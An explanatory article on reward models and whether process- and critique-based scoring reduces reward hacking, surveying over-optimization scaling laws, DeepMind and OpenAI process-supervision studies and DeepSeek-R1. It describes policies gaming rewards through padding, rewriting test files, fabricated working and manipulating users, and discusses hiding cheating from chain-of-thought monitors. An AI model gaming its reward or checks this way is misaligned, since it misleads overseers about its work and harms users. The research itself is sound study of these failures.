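# Process-based and critique-based reward models, and whether they reduce reward hacking

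## How reward models are trained and how they are gamed

A reward model is a machine-learning model that assigns a numerical score to the output of another model, called the policy. Developers of large language models use reward models when they cannot write down what makes an answer good, but they or people they pay can recognise a good answer. Developers use the scores either to choose among the policy's answers or to train the policy to give better ones.

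Most reward models score a whole answer at once. There are two alternatives. Process reward models score each step of a solution, and critique-based reward models give a score and also write an assessment or learn from written ones. Researchers hope these models will help people oversee the reasoning behind an answer and be harder for a policy to game. To judge whether they do, readers need to know how ordinary reward models work and how they fail.

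### From human judgments to a score

After pretraining, a language model only continues text. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) gives the example of Llama 3.1 405B Base, a large open model. Prompted with "The president of the united states in 2006 was", it named George W. Bush and then went on to gambling law and plant breeders' rights. The classic remedy is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Developers train the model to follow instructions, then collect human preferences and fit a reward model to them, and finally optimize the language model against the reward model's scores.

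The human input is usually a comparison: an annotator reads two answers to the same prompt and marks the better one. A pairwise preference model turns such marks into scores with a formula that the statisticians Bradley and Terry published in 1952:

P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(r_A − r_B), where sigmoid(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

Here r_A and r_B are the scores that the model gives to answers A and B. Suppose they are 1.5 and 0.5. The difference is 1, and sigmoid(1) is about 0.73, so the model predicts that an annotator would choose A 73% of the time. The training penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the annotator's actual choice. It is 0.31 if the annotator chose A and 1.31 if the annotator chose B. Each update shifts the scores to reduce this penalty, and the shift is larger when the model gave the actual choice a lower probability. After enough comparisons,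 the model can score answers that no human has read.

The formula uses only the difference between scores, so scores of 11.5 and 10.5 would also give 0.73. A score of 1.5 therefore has meaning only relative to other scores. A high score means roughly that people would pick the response over the alternatives, not that it is correct.

Some tasks have a correct answer, which developers can use instead of preferences. A verifiable reward comes from a rule rather than a learned judge, such as whether an answer matches a known one or code passes a set of tests. An outcome reward model is a learned model that predicts whether a whole solution reaches the right final answer. It can score solutions when no known answer is available, but its predictions can be wrong. According to Lambert, preference training now mostly shapes style and other qualities that are hard to quantify, while verifiable rewards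 improve performance in domains where a program can check the result.

### Picking answers and training on scores

The simplest use of a reward model is best-of-N. The policy generates N answers to a prompt, the reward model scores them, and the system keeps the one with the highest score. This leaves the policy unchanged but takes N times the computing of a single answer.

Reinforcement learning changes the policy itself so that high-scoring answers become more likely. One widely used method is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which the Chinese lab DeepSeek introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). The policy writes a group of answers to one question, and each answer gets a score. GRPO subtracts the group's average from each score and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. The policy then becomes more likely to write the answers that scored above the average and less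 likely to write those that scored below it. GRPO also caps how much any one update can gain from shifting the probabilities and penalizes the policy for drifting away from a reference copy of the model.

If one of four answers is right and scores 1 while the rest score 0, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so the right answer gets +1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. Training therefore strongly reinforces a rare success. If all four answers score the same, training neither reinforces nor discourages any of them. An older method, Proximal Policy Optimization, trains a second network of about the policy's size to estimate how well an answer is likely to do. GRPO uses the group average instead, which saves a good deal of memory and computing.

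In the basic version, every token (a word or piece of a word) in an answer gets the same training signal.

### Reward hacking and the over-optimization curve

Reward hacking means raising the score by exploiting flaws in the reward, without doing the task better. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) traces it to the gap between what developers want and the proxy they can compute. The survey also cites a stricter formal definition, which requires that optimizing the proxy make true performance worse. The looser definition is more useful here, because a policy that earns more reward without doing the task better is already a problem for anyone who relies on the score.

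Policies often exploit preference models through the style of their answers. Lambert's course slides give as examples long, confident-sounding answers that are no more helpful, and repetition of rare tokens that happen to trigger a quirk in the reward model's training. Verifiable rewards prevent this, but a policy can still guess the answer and make up the working or, if it has access to the test files, rewrite the tests. In December 2026, Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* showed agents still cheating on ordinary tasks, in 0.8% of runs with OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 18.6% with Google's Gemini 4 Hydrogen.

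In the classic study *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) examined what happens to real quality as a policy pushes a learned score higher. Human labels were too expensive for the number of measurements they needed, so they replaced the human judges with a reward model of 6 billion parameters and treated its "gold" score as the truth. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers, and trained smaller proxy reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on most of those labels. Then they optimized against a proxy and tracked the gold score.

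The gold score rose at first and later fell, while the proxy score kept climbing. For best-of-N the curve fits a simple formula:

R(d) = d(α − βd)

R is the gain in gold score over the starting policy. d measures how far optimization has moved the distribution of answers, and is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the optimized policy and the starting one. KL divergence measures how much two probability distributions differ, and is zero when they are identical. For best-of-N, it equals ln N − (N − 1)/N, so it depends only on N. The constants α and β come from fitting the curve, and depend on factors such as the size of the proxy and the amount of data used to train it.

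R = αd − βd² has slope α − 2βd, so the gain peaks at d = α/(2β), where it is α²/(4β). At twice that distance the gain is zero, and beyond it the optimized answers are worse than the ones the policy started with.

With the invented values α = 1 and β = 0.25, the gain peaks at 1 when d = 2. This is a KL divergence of 4, which best-of-N reaches with about 150 samples. With about 22,000 samples, d is 3 and the gain has dropped to 0.75. The proxy score keeps rising over this range, so someone who watched only that score would see no reason to stop sampling.

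Gao and colleagues chose this formula using data up to N = 1,000, then tested it in an experiment with N up to 60,000. It held up, so the formula fits data beyond those used to choose it. Reinforcement learning also produced a rise and fall, but with a different formula, R(d) = d(α − β log d), and it needed far more KL divergence than best-of-N for the same gain. The distance d is therefore suitable for comparing runs of one method but is a poor measure for comparing different methods.

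If the proxy were the gold score plus independent random error, optimization would partly select answers with errors that happened to raise their proxy scores, so the gold score would lag behind the proxy but still rise. Gao and colleagues prove this for well-behaved noise. The measured gold scores eventually fall, so either the errors are not well-behaved or the proxy rewards things in extreme answers that the gold model does not.

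Larger proxies and more data both helped in their experiments, although with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons the proxies hardly beat chance. A larger policy gained less from optimization than a smaller one, and its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence. An explicit penalty on KL divergence, the usual safeguard, did no better than stopping the training early, though they warned that this might depend on their settings. The gold scorer is itself a reward model, which is an obvious weakness of the set-up. "True quality" here means agreement with a bigger model, so a policy that fooled both models would look like a success.

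In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) found the same pattern in methods that skip the separate reward model and train the policy directly on preference pairs. They used GPT-4's verdicts in place of a gold score, and the 2022 formula for reinforcement learning fitted their results well. Correcting for answer length did not remove the effect and may have made it worse, which suggests that verbosity was not the only cause.

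How much can more preference data buy? Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, proved an upper limit in a simplified model where the true quality of answers follows a bell curve:

gain ≤ σ √(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

K is the allowed KL divergence, M the number of comparisons, σ the spread in quality among answers, and p the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. The limit depends on the smaller of two terms, K and the logarithm. While K is smaller, the limit grows in proportion to √K, which is Gao and colleagues' d. Once K passes the logarithm, further optimization cannot raise the limit. Only more data can, and it does so very slowly, because comparisons carry information only about the answers that appear in them. At best the policy finds the best of those answers, and the best of m draws from a bell curve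 improves only like √log m.

They then tested how peak gold score depends on the number of comparisons, M, using a 70-billion-parameter reward model as gold and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. For the smallest proxy, a fit using √log M explained 99.2% of the variation in peak gold score. Log M did almost as well, at 99.0%, while M itself explained only 57%, so the exact form is less certain than the finding that gains slow as data grows. Increasing M 500-fold, from 600 to 300,000, raises √log M by only about 40%. A developer who buys more comparisons to limit over-optimization should therefore expect steeply diminishing returns.

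All of these curves come from reward models trained on preferences between whole answers. They are a reason to look for something better, but they don't show whether the curves for reward models that score each step or write critiques would also peak and then fall.

### One wrong step, four labels

An example shows what the alternatives might add. The problem: a tank holds 64 litres and contains 16. What percentage of it is full? The policy writes:

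1. The full fraction is 16/64.
2. Cancel the 6 on the top with the 6 on the bottom, which leaves 1/4.
3. 1/4 is 25%, so the answer is 25%.

The answer is right, but step 2 is invalid because it cancels a common digit rather than a common factor. The same move turns 13/39 into 1/9, when the true value is 1/3.

| Kind of label | What it records about this solution | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
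| Preference | Better or worse than one rival answer | Where either answer goes wrong, and whether either is right |
| Outcome | 1, since 25% matches the known answer | The bad cancellation |
| Step | 1, 0, 1 | Why step 2 is wrong |
| Written critique | "Step 2 cancels digits instead of common factors and gets 1/4 by luck", with a low score | Nothing that matters here, if the critique is true |

The preference label depends heavily on the annotator and on the solution this one is compared with. A careful annotator would mark this solution as worse than one that divides top and bottom by 16. A hurried annotator who sees that both reach 25% might choose by layout. This solution would probably be preferred to one that ends in 20%, despite its bad step. The last two kinds of label can also be combined. *A Survey of Process Reward Models* (Zheng, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes "generative"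 process reward models, which write out a check of a step before they score it.

If this solution is used in GRPO with an outcome reward, and it is the only one of four to reach 25%, it gets an advantage of +1.73, and so does every token in it, including the digit-cancelling. Pan, Liang and Lin (2026) state in *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* that it is hard to work out which part of an answer deserves the credit because an outcome reward is zero everywhere except at the end. One lucky cancellation is a mistake, not a hack, but such moves start to matter when training makes them more common by rewarding them. The usual measure of this problem is trace error, the share of solutions with a correct final answer that contain at least one wrong reasoning step.

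### Two distinctions

Claims that step scores or critiques "work better" depend on the baseline, and two very different ones are used. One is a pairwise preference model, which is trained on human preferences. The other is a final-answer check, in which a rule or an outcome reward model tests whether the result is right. Many experiments on step scores use only the final-answer check. *DeepSeekMath* is typical. It describes an outcome version and a step-scored version of GRPO, and the labels for its reward models come from answer checks, not human preferences. Better results from step scores in such a set-up are evidence about mathematics with known answers, but only weak evidence about the flattery and padding that preference models fail to penalize.

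It also matters which text the reward model reads. A chain of thought is the text that a model writes while reasoning. Sometimes it is part of the answer, like the three steps about the tank, and readers can check it and reasonably want it to be correct. Many current models also write a long private chain of thought before the answer, which users may never see. Developers can read that text to find out what a model is doing, for instance whether it is planning to cheat on a test. Monitorability is how well such reading works. Penalizing private reasoning that looks bad might yield better reasoning, or it might yield reasoning that merely looks better, in which case developers have lost a source of warning. Leaving the private text out of the score does not fully shield it either, because an update like GRPO's acts on every token the policy wrote, including the private reasoning.

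Researchers disagree about how to reduce reward hacking, but most proposals fall into four groups. Some researchers would score every step, so that reaching the right answer through luck or made-up reasoning no longer earns full reward. Others would reward only outcomes that a rule can check, arguing that any learned judge, whether of steps or whole answers, gives the policy something more to exploit. Supporters of critique-based models want the judge to write out its reasons so that a person or another model can check the verdict. A fourth group would leave private reasoning ungraded, even if developers grade the visible answer strictly, so that the reasoning stays honest enough to be worth reading.

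## The case for scoring every step

The case for scoring each step began as a safety argument. The main evidence that step scores also help pick correct answers came later, from two studies published in 2022 and 2023. Both used mathematics problems and compared step scores with final-answer checks, not with pairwise preference models.

### Why supervise the process

The best-known early statement of this case is *Supervise Process, not Outcomes*, which Andreas Stuhlmüller and Jungwon Byun published in April 2022 for Ought, the research organisation behind the AI research assistant Elicit. It places machine-learning systems on a spectrum. At one end, developers optimize the whole system against a measure of its final results. At the other, people break a task into parts they understand and supervise the reasoning in each part. Stuhlmüller and Byun said that little in the argument was new,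 and credited most of the new ideas to Paul Christiano and Jonathan Uesato.

People trust many things because of how they work. Engineers expected the James Webb Space Telescope to work because they understood its parts and the plan for deploying it, even though they had no track record from similar telescopes. Stuhlmüller and Byun wanted to extend this kind of trust to tasks such as forecasting the effects of a policy decades ahead. The results of such a forecast arrive too late to train on, but a person can still judge whether each step makes sense.

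Their other reason was to avoid gaming. Any measure of results is a proxy, and a capable enough system may find it easier to corrupt the measure than to do the task, for instance by compromising the sensors that feed it. A system that isn't rewarded for results has no incentive to do this, which they called "safety by construction".

*Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues at DeepMind, 2022) describes a hypothetical assistant that deals with the same users repeatedly and is rewarded in training for their overall satisfaction. It can score well by steering them towards preferences that are easier to satisfy. If people instead rate each action on its own merits, the assistant might still change what its users want later, but the change would not raise the reward for the action that caused it, so training would not reinforce that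 action. Developers could also penalize manipulation, but only where they can detect it.

This version of the argument is more about actions in the world than steps in algebra. *Thoughts on process based supervision*, a post on the Alignment Forum, traces it from Ought to the writer Holden Karnofsky and notes that it is now also called MONA, short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval".

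*Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues at OpenAI, 2023) added a more practical reason. On a hard problem, most of a policy's attempts contain an error, so the label "wrong" carries little information. A step label shows how many steps were sound and which one failed. Lightman and colleagues also expected that rewarding steps people endorse would produce reasoning people can follow, whereas rewarding outcomes might reinforce any strategy that works, even an unreadable one.

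A process reward model provides only part of this. Ought wanted every component of a system to have a role that people understand, but a process reward model is an opaque network. Developers train it on human judgments, then use it to judge steps that nobody reads. A policy trained against it earns reward for steps that the network rates as correct, and that rating is also a proxy, though perhaps a closer one.

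The written steps may also differ from the computation that produced the answer. Uesato and colleagues warn that most of the reasoning may happen inside the network, and that this matters most where a model might deceive. They also acknowledge that people must understand a task before they can supervise it step by step. For example, a developer can measure a computer chip's power use and area and optimize the layout for both, but needs detailed knowledge of chip design to judge the placement of each component.

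Process supervision also has to compete with outcome-based training on performance. Ought conceded that developers could almost always do better on any single metric by training the whole system end to end, and said that outcome-based approaches had historically won in machine learning. Its researchers Reppert, Rachbach and colleagues (2023) nevertheless got good results by dividing tasks by hand. In *Iterated Decomposition*, they split the reading of scientific papers into smaller questions, inspected where a language model went wrong, and refined the parts that failed. Accuracy at describing the placebo in a clinical trial rose from 25% to 65%. They still expected outcome-based training to "crush" process supervision on performance unless better tools arrived.

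Developers may soon abandon a safer training method if it makes models less accurate, so it matters to the safety case whether scoring each step also leads to more correct final answers.

### From labelled steps to a score

*VersaPRM* (2025) describes a process reward model as giving each step of a solution a score between 0 and 1. To build one, developers have to divide solutions into steps, label the steps, train a model to predict the labels, and choose a rule for combining the step scores into one.

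The DeepMind and OpenAI teams both divided solutions into steps crudely, by having the policy write one step per line so that a program could split the solution at the line breaks.

To label the steps, people read a solution and look for the first bad one. Uesato and colleagues asked annotators for the first "major mistake", meaning a step that contains wrong information or that the policy would have to undo before it could reach the right solution. Every step before it counts as correct and every later step as incorrect. OpenAI's labellers marked steps as positive, negative or neutral, where a neutral step is correct and reasonable but makes no progress. They left every step after the first negative one unlabelled.

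If each step is judged on its own, the three steps in the water tank problem score 1, 0 and 1, because the third step is right that 1/4 is 25%. Under DeepMind's rule, they score 1, 0 and 0. Under OpenAI's, the first two score 1 and 0, and the third gets no score.

Lightman and colleagues gave two reasons for stopping at the first mistake. Without a known answer to check against, a person judging whether a solution is right has to look for its first mistake anyway, so labeling the steps takes little extra work. Stopping there also makes the comparison with outcome labels cleaner, because both kinds of label carry the same information about a correct solution, and for an incorrect one the step labels add only the location of the first mistake.

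The rule suits solutions that go straight from start to finish. Many newer models produce long chains of thought in which they go back and correct their mistakes. For such reasoning, *Beyond the First Error* (2025) proposes labelling a step that follows a mistake as wrong if it builds on the mistake, and as right if it corrects the mistake or starts a sound new approach.

Once the steps have been labeled, the model is trained to predict one more token after the last token of each step, which stands for "correct" or "incorrect". The step's score is the probability the model gives to "correct". As with preference models, the training penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the human label. At test time, a single pass over the solution produces all the scores.

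The remaining choice is the rule for combining step scores into one score for the whole solution. Suppose solution A has step scores of 0.98, 0.95, 0.30 and 0.90, and solution B has 0.80 for each of its four steps.

| Rule | Solution A | Solution B | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product of all scores | 0.25 | 0.41 | B |
| Minimum | 0.30 | 0.80 | B |
| Mean | 0.78 | 0.80 | B |
| Last score | 0.90 | 0.80 | A |

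The product has a clear justification when labelling stops at the first error. Every step with a label then follows a run of correct steps, so the score for step i estimates the probability that this step is correct given that the earlier ones are. By the chain rule of probability,

P(all k steps correct) = P(step 1 correct) × P(step 2 correct, given step 1) × … × P(step k correct, given all earlier steps)

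For solution A, the result is a 0.25 chance that the whole solution is sound. This works even if the steps aren't independent. A high score late in the solution, such as the 0.90 here, means little if step 3 is wrong, because this kind of training includes no examples of steps that follow an error.

Multiplying the step scores penalizes long solutions. Twenty steps at 0.98 each give 0.67, while five steps at 0.93 each give 0.70, so the shorter solution scores higher even though each of its steps is less certain. Using the minimum step score avoids this, but it ignores every score except the lowest.

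With human labels, these two rules perform almost equally well. In the OpenAI study, selecting solutions by the product solved 78.2% of the test problems, and selecting by the minimum solved 77.6%. *The Bidirectional Process Reward Model* (2025) reports that the mean did slightly better than the minimum. The maximum did badly, as expected, since a single good step can give a flawed solution a high score. The paper still uses the minimum by default because one error invalidates a proof.

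Using only the last score is a stranger choice, since it leaves out the 0.30 in solution A. Whether it makes sense depends on what the scores mean. Under DeepMind's labels, the last score estimates whether everything up to that point is correct, so it already covers the whole solution. Some later models learn from labels computed from outcomes, and their scores estimate the chance of eventually reaching the right answer, so multiplying them counts the same information several times. *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) found that the last score clearly beat the product and the minimum for these models, and that the order was reversed for models trained on human labels.

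*Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally can be More Effective than Scaling Model Parameters* (2024) also got its best results by selecting solutions on the last step's score alone, with labels computed from outcomes. Its process reward model still beat an outcome reward model. The paper suggests that training on steps gives the network a better internal representation of a solution, whether or not anyone later uses the step scores. If so, better selection is weak evidence that the individual scores are accurate enough for a person to rely on. The rule for combining step scores does not always matter. In *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026), which trains its scorer without human labels, using the last score and using their product gave average results within about one point of each other for each of four policies.

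### Right answers with wrong working

Uesato and colleagues ran the first thorough comparison of the two kinds of supervision on a natural-language task. They used a 70-billion-parameter language model and GSM8K, a collection of grade-school word problems with whole-number answers. The model was weak by today's standards, getting 77.7% of the problems wrong when given a few worked examples and a single attempt. The study is still useful because people checked the reasoning as well as the answers.

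The team trained the most process-based policy to imitate the step-by-step solutions that people had written for the dataset. The most outcome-based policy started from five worked examples in its prompt, generated its own solutions, and trained on those that reached the right answer. Other policies trained on outputs that a reward model preferred. Each policy then generated 96 solutions to every test problem, and the team selected one by majority vote or with a reward model. The reward-model method added up the scores of all solutions that shared a final answer, picked the answer with the highest total, and kept the highest-scoring solution that gave it.

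For the process reward model, annotators labelled 1,560 solutions to 530 problems, which gave 9,856 step labels. Candidates for this work had to locate the first major mistake in at least three of four solutions, and only 21 of 91 joined the pool. The team later discarded the work of four of those 21 because they disagreed too often with the others. The approach assumes that people can check a step they understand, but finding people who could do this took a good deal of screening, even for school arithmetic.

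| Training of the policy | Selection | Final-answer error | Trace error (range) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final answers only | Majority vote | 23.5% | 19.8% (7.9–31.7) |
| Imitation of human solutions | Majority vote | 22.3% | 11.4% (4.8–18.0) |
| Final answers only | Outcome model | 16.6% | 12.4% (2.1–22.8) |
| Imitation | Outcome model | 14.8% | 4.4% (0.6–8.3) |
| Imitation | Process model | 14.1% | 3.5% (0.5–6.5) |
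| Imitation, then final answers | Outcome model | 14.2% | 3.7% (0.5–6.9) |
| Outcome-model scores only | Outcome model | 13.8% | 5.5% (2.6–8.4) |
| Imitation, then outcome-model scores | Outcome model | 12.7% | 3.4% (0.0–6.8) |
| Imitation, then step scores | Process model | 12.9% | 3.8% (0.5–7.1) |

Outcome and process supervision led to similar error rates on final answers. With majority voting, the policy trained only on final answers had an error rate of 23.5%, compared with 22.3% for the policy trained to imitate human solutions. Outcome supervision is more efficient when only the answer matters, because it needed one to four tokens of human-supplied labels per problem, while imitation needed hundreds.

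A policy trained on final answers could reach the right answer through wrong working. One problem asked how many face masks a man uses every two days if he uses six a day. The policy wrote that "there are 2 days in a day", multiplied six by two, and got the right answer, 12. Using an outcome model to select solutions reduced the trace error of such policies to 12.4%. Two other policies were first trained to imitate people. The one then trained on step scores had a trace error of 3.8%, and the one then trained on an outcome model's scores had 3.4%.

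Uesato and colleagues give 12.4% as the lowest trace error for any policy trained directly on final answers. But their table also includes a policy that first imitated human solutions and then trained on final answers, and its trace error was 3.7% with the same kind of selection. So the 12.4% applies to policies that had never trained on human-written solutions, and a good part of the apparent harm from outcome rewards may come from not having good examples to start from.

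The trace error rates are also very uncertain. Two raters judged about 200 correct-answer solutions from each policy. The lower end of each range counts only solutions where both raters found an error, and the upper end counts those where either did. For the policy with 12.4%, both raters found an error in about four solutions, and at least one did in about 45. They gave the same verdict on 87% of solutions overall, but most solutions were fine, so they would often have agreed by chance. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for this and is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was only 0.34. It was 0.915 on the training data, where the task was mostly to find the first mistake in solutions to harder problems.

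The study prints five randomly chosen "errors" from the policy trained on final answers, including a correct solution that a rater had marked down for a blank line. People found it much harder to agree about flawed reasoning behind a right answer, which is where step labels are supposed to be most useful.

The most surprising result is that the outcome reward model, which was trained only on whether solutions ended in the right answer, matched human step labels more often than its own training labels (85% against 77%, averaged over all steps). Uesato and colleagues suspect that recognising a sound step was easier for the network than working out the answer and checking the solution against it. That would explain why training on the outcome model's scores cut trace error from 12.4% to 5.5% for policies that had never imitated human solutions, and why the process model improved so little on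 the outcome model. When each model selected from solutions by the same policy, which had been trained to imitate human solutions, trace error was 4.4% with the outcome model and 3.5% with the process model, a difference much smaller than the disagreement between raters. The two models were also not independent, because the process model started from the outcome model's parameters.

They warn that this may not generalise beyond mathematics. In mathematics a bad step usually leads to a wrong answer, so a model that learns to predict right answers also learns to look for good steps. In other domains a bad step may improve the outcome. Manipulating users, for example, can raise their reported satisfaction, and an outcome model might learn to score that manipulation highly. School arithmetic is therefore a mild test of the safety argument, because bad reasoning rarely produces a right answer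 there.

The policies with cleaner reasoning benefited more when the system could decline the 30% of problems on which its reward model was least confident. Error on the remaining problems fell about fivefold for the policy trained by imitation, from 14.1% to 2.7% with the process model, but only threefold for the policy trained on final answers. On pre-algebra problems from MATH, a harder collection, every policy failed on 60% to 70%, and the kind of supervision made no visible difference.

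### Eight hundred thousand labels

Lightman and colleagues repeated the comparison with harder problems (from MATH), a stronger policy model (a version of GPT-4) and far more labels. They released the labels as PRM800K, which contains about 800,000 step labels on 75,000 solutions, nearly fifty times as many solutions as DeepMind's annotators had labelled. This study is also dated, because it predates models that write a long private chain of thought before they answer.

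Labellers knew the correct final answer but had no reference solution, so that they would not favour one route to it. They mostly read solutions that the current process reward model had scored highly but that ended in a wrong answer. The team retrained the model as labels came in and used it to pick the next batch. As a result, only 14% of the solutions in the full dataset reach the right answer. This is an efficient way to find errors that a scorer misses, but it leaves relatively few examples of right answers reached through bad steps.

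The main test was best-of-N on 500 held-out problems, with up to 1,860 solutions per problem. A second test, with 100 solutions per problem, used questions from recent American school exams and mathematics competitions that appeared after the model's pretraining data was gathered.

| Test | Process model | Outcome model | Majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH (500 problems) | 78.2% | 72.4% | 69.6% |
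| Newer exam questions (234) | 72.9% | 63.8% | 61.3% |
| of which: AP Calculus (45) | 86.7% | 68.9% | 80.0% |
| AP Chemistry (60) | 80.0% | 68.9% | 71.7% |
| AP Physics (45) | 86.7% | 77.8% | 82.2% |
| AMC competitions (84) | 53.2% | 49.1% | 32.8% |

The process model's nine-point lead on the newer questions amounts to about 21 questions, so the figures for single subjects are rough. Still, it came first in all four subjects, while the outcome model did worse than a plain majority vote in calculus, chemistry and physics. Both models had trained on mathematics, and the step scores seem to have transferred better, at least to moderately different subjects such as physics and chemistry.

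These figures do not isolate the effect of step labels, because the two reward models were trained on different data. The outcome model had 100 randomly drawn solutions per problem, more than ten times as many as the process model, whose solutions were chosen to be deceptive. The outcome model's training data also labeled solutions as correct when they reached the right answer through faulty reasoning.

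To separate these effects, the team used the large process model in place of human labellers and trained small reward models on identical sets of solutions. Some learned from its label for each step. Others learned from a single verdict on the whole solution, which was positive only if the large model accepted every step. A third group learned only from whether the final answer was right. The models trained on step labels were best at selecting solutions at every dataset size, from one solution per problem to 200. Those trained on the single verdict came second, and those trained on the final answer came last.

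The difference between the second and third groups reflects the harm of rewarding solutions that reach the right answer by luck. The difference between the first and second is better evidence for step scoring, because both groups learned from the same judge and only the first learned where the errors were. Gao and colleagues also used a large reward model in place of people, but they measured success by that model's score. In this experiment, success meant reaching the true final answer, so small models could not score well merely by sharing the large model's mistakes.

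The same arrangement let the team measure how much it helps to choose which solutions to label. A small model scored 1,000 solutions to each problem. Four-fifths of the training set came from the wrong-answer solutions it rated most convincing, and the rest from the most convincing of those that remained. The team estimated that each label chosen this way was about 2.6 times as useful as a label on a randomly chosen solution. Retraining the small model along the way should have helped further, but it was unstable for reasons they could not find.

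Lightman and colleagues attributed the difference between their result, in which step labels did better, and DeepMind's near tie on final answers to scale. In their controlled comparison, a small number of step labels did about as well as a large number of outcome labels, which matches DeepMind's result. The advantage appeared when both kinds of model were trained on the same number of solutions. The harder problems may also have contributed, because when nearly every attempt contains an error, most of the difficulty is in finding it.

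Safer methods usually reduce performance somewhat, a loss that researchers call an alignment tax. In *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision* (2023), its announcement of the study, OpenAI said that process supervision had a negative alignment tax, at least in mathematics, because it was both safer and more accurate. The accuracy claim has good support, but the safety claim rests on the argument alone, since the study counted correct final answers and did not measure trace error. The announcement also describes a model trained by rewarding each correct step, which suggests that the policy had learned from the scores. In fact, Lightman and colleagues trained no policy against their reward models and used the scores only to choose among finished solutions.

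The study therefore does not test reward hacking under training, but it does offer a hint about hacking by selection. With 1,860 samples, best-of-N reaches a KL divergence of about 6.5 from the original policy, enough to expose a weak scorer's flaws. On the easiest fifth of the problems, the outcome model's choices got slightly worse as the number of samples grew, because a larger pool contained more wrong solutions that it scored highly. The process model's choices from the same solutions did not get worse, and its lead over the whole test widened with more samples.

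The process model also accepted some incorrect steps. In a problem about two people exchanging coloured balls, it accepted a step that counted five ways to make a swap when there were ten. It also accepted a claim that a sequence repeats every 12 terms when the true period is 10. Training the policy to maximise these scores could have made such errors more common.

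## The case for rewarding outcomes

A developer can avoid the risk of training a policy on a flawed step scorer by rewarding outcomes instead. DeepSeek did this with R1, an open reasoning model released in January 2025, which learned mathematics and coding mainly from rewards for correct final answers. *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang et al., 2025) explains why the team tried process reward models and then dropped them. Two months later, a theoretical paper cast doubt on whether feedback on each step makes learning much easier. Other researchers had meanwhile found ways to compute step scores from outcomes without human labels, though these scores don't measure whether a step is correct.

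### Why DeepSeek dropped step scores

The team first trained an experimental version, R1-Zero, by applying GRPO directly to a pretrained base model, with 16 sampled answers per question. The policy earned a verifiable reward for right answers and another for putting its reasoning between set markers. Neither reward depended on the content of the reasoning. Accuracy on AIME 2024, a competition for American high-school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. The policy's answers also grew much longer, and as it began to check its work, words such as "wait" and "mistake" became five to seven times as common. Guo and colleagues had left the reasoning unconstrained because they suspected that human ideas of good reasoning would limit what the policy could discover.

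Their objections to process reward models were in section 4.2 of the paper's first version and are now in Appendix G.2, under "Unsuccessful Attempts". They found it hard to define a step in general reasoning. Splitting at line breaks works for a short school solution, but less well for a long chain of thought that drops an idea and returns to it later. They also found it hard to decide whether a step is right, since automatic labels may be poor and people cannot label enough steps. Finally, they held that a learned step scorer "inevitably leads to reward hacking" and that developers must then retrain it, which takes computing power and complicates training.

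The appendix gives no measurements for any of this. For the claim about hacking, it cites Gao and colleagues, who tested reward models that score whole answers, not steps. Guo and colleagues also concede that process reward models are good at choosing among finished answers and at guiding a search. They say the benefit in large-scale reinforcement learning was small for the computing it took, but that their failure doesn't prove the approach cannot work. Their account deserves some weight because they built a leading model, but it isn't a controlled comparison.

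The one case of hacking that the paper documents involved a pairwise preference model, which the team used for requests without a checkable answer, such as creative writing. They trained it on 66,000 pairs of answers. An earlier DeepSeek model judged each pair four times with the order shuffled, and the team kept only the pairs with clear verdicts. They also matched the lengths of preferred and rejected answers so that the reward model would not learn to favour long ones. When they trained a policy on its scores, the reward rose while performance on competitive programming problems fell. They therefore used preference rewards only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in R1's final stage of training. This supports their distrust of learned judges, but it is not evidence that a step scorer would be easier or harder to hack than a preference model.

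Guo and colleagues found that a language model was also a robust source of reward when it compared a short answer with a known correct one. They regard large-scale reinforcement learning as an open problem for tasks such as writing, where no such answer exists. They left mathematical proofs out of training because it is hard to determine whether a proof is correct. This is a serious gap, since a proof has no answer separate from its steps.

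Rewarding only outcomes also made the reasoning harder to oversee. R1-Zero's chains of thought were difficult to read and sometimes switched between English and Chinese. For R1, the team added a reward equal to the share of words in the right language, even though this slightly worsened performance. So even the best-known model trained on outcomes was partly rewarded for the language of its reasoning, though a simple rule computed that reward. Outcome rewards have nevertheless remained the usual choice. In July 2026, Zheng and colleagues described conventional alignment as dominated by reward models that judge only final answers.

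### Does step feedback make learning easier?

A common argument for step labels is that a single score at the end of a long solution carries too little information. *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (Jia, Rakhlin and Xie, 2025) examines this claim mathematically, using a policy that takes H steps and earns some reward at each. The developer sees the reward for every step under process supervision, but only the total under outcome supervision. With only the totals, the developer can still fit a function that assigns a reward to each step so that the sums match the recorded totals.

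The recorded attempts come from an old policy, but the developer wants to train a new one that behaves differently. The records are useful only if the old policy sometimes did what the new one does. Coverage measures this as the largest ratio, over all situations and actions, of how often the new policy takes an action in a situation to how often the old policy took it.

Suppose a task consists of ten moves, left or right, and the situation at each move doesn't depend on earlier choices. The old policy flipped a coin each time, and the new one always goes left. The new policy makes each left move twice as often as the old one did, so the coverage ratio is 2. But it produces the whole sequence of ten left moves 2¹⁰ = 1,024 times as often. A total belongs to a whole sequence, so it seemed that outcome supervision would have to contend with the larger number, which grows exponentially with the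 number of steps. Jia and colleagues proved that the smaller one is enough:

error ≲ H^(3/2) · √(C · log(|R|/δ) / n)

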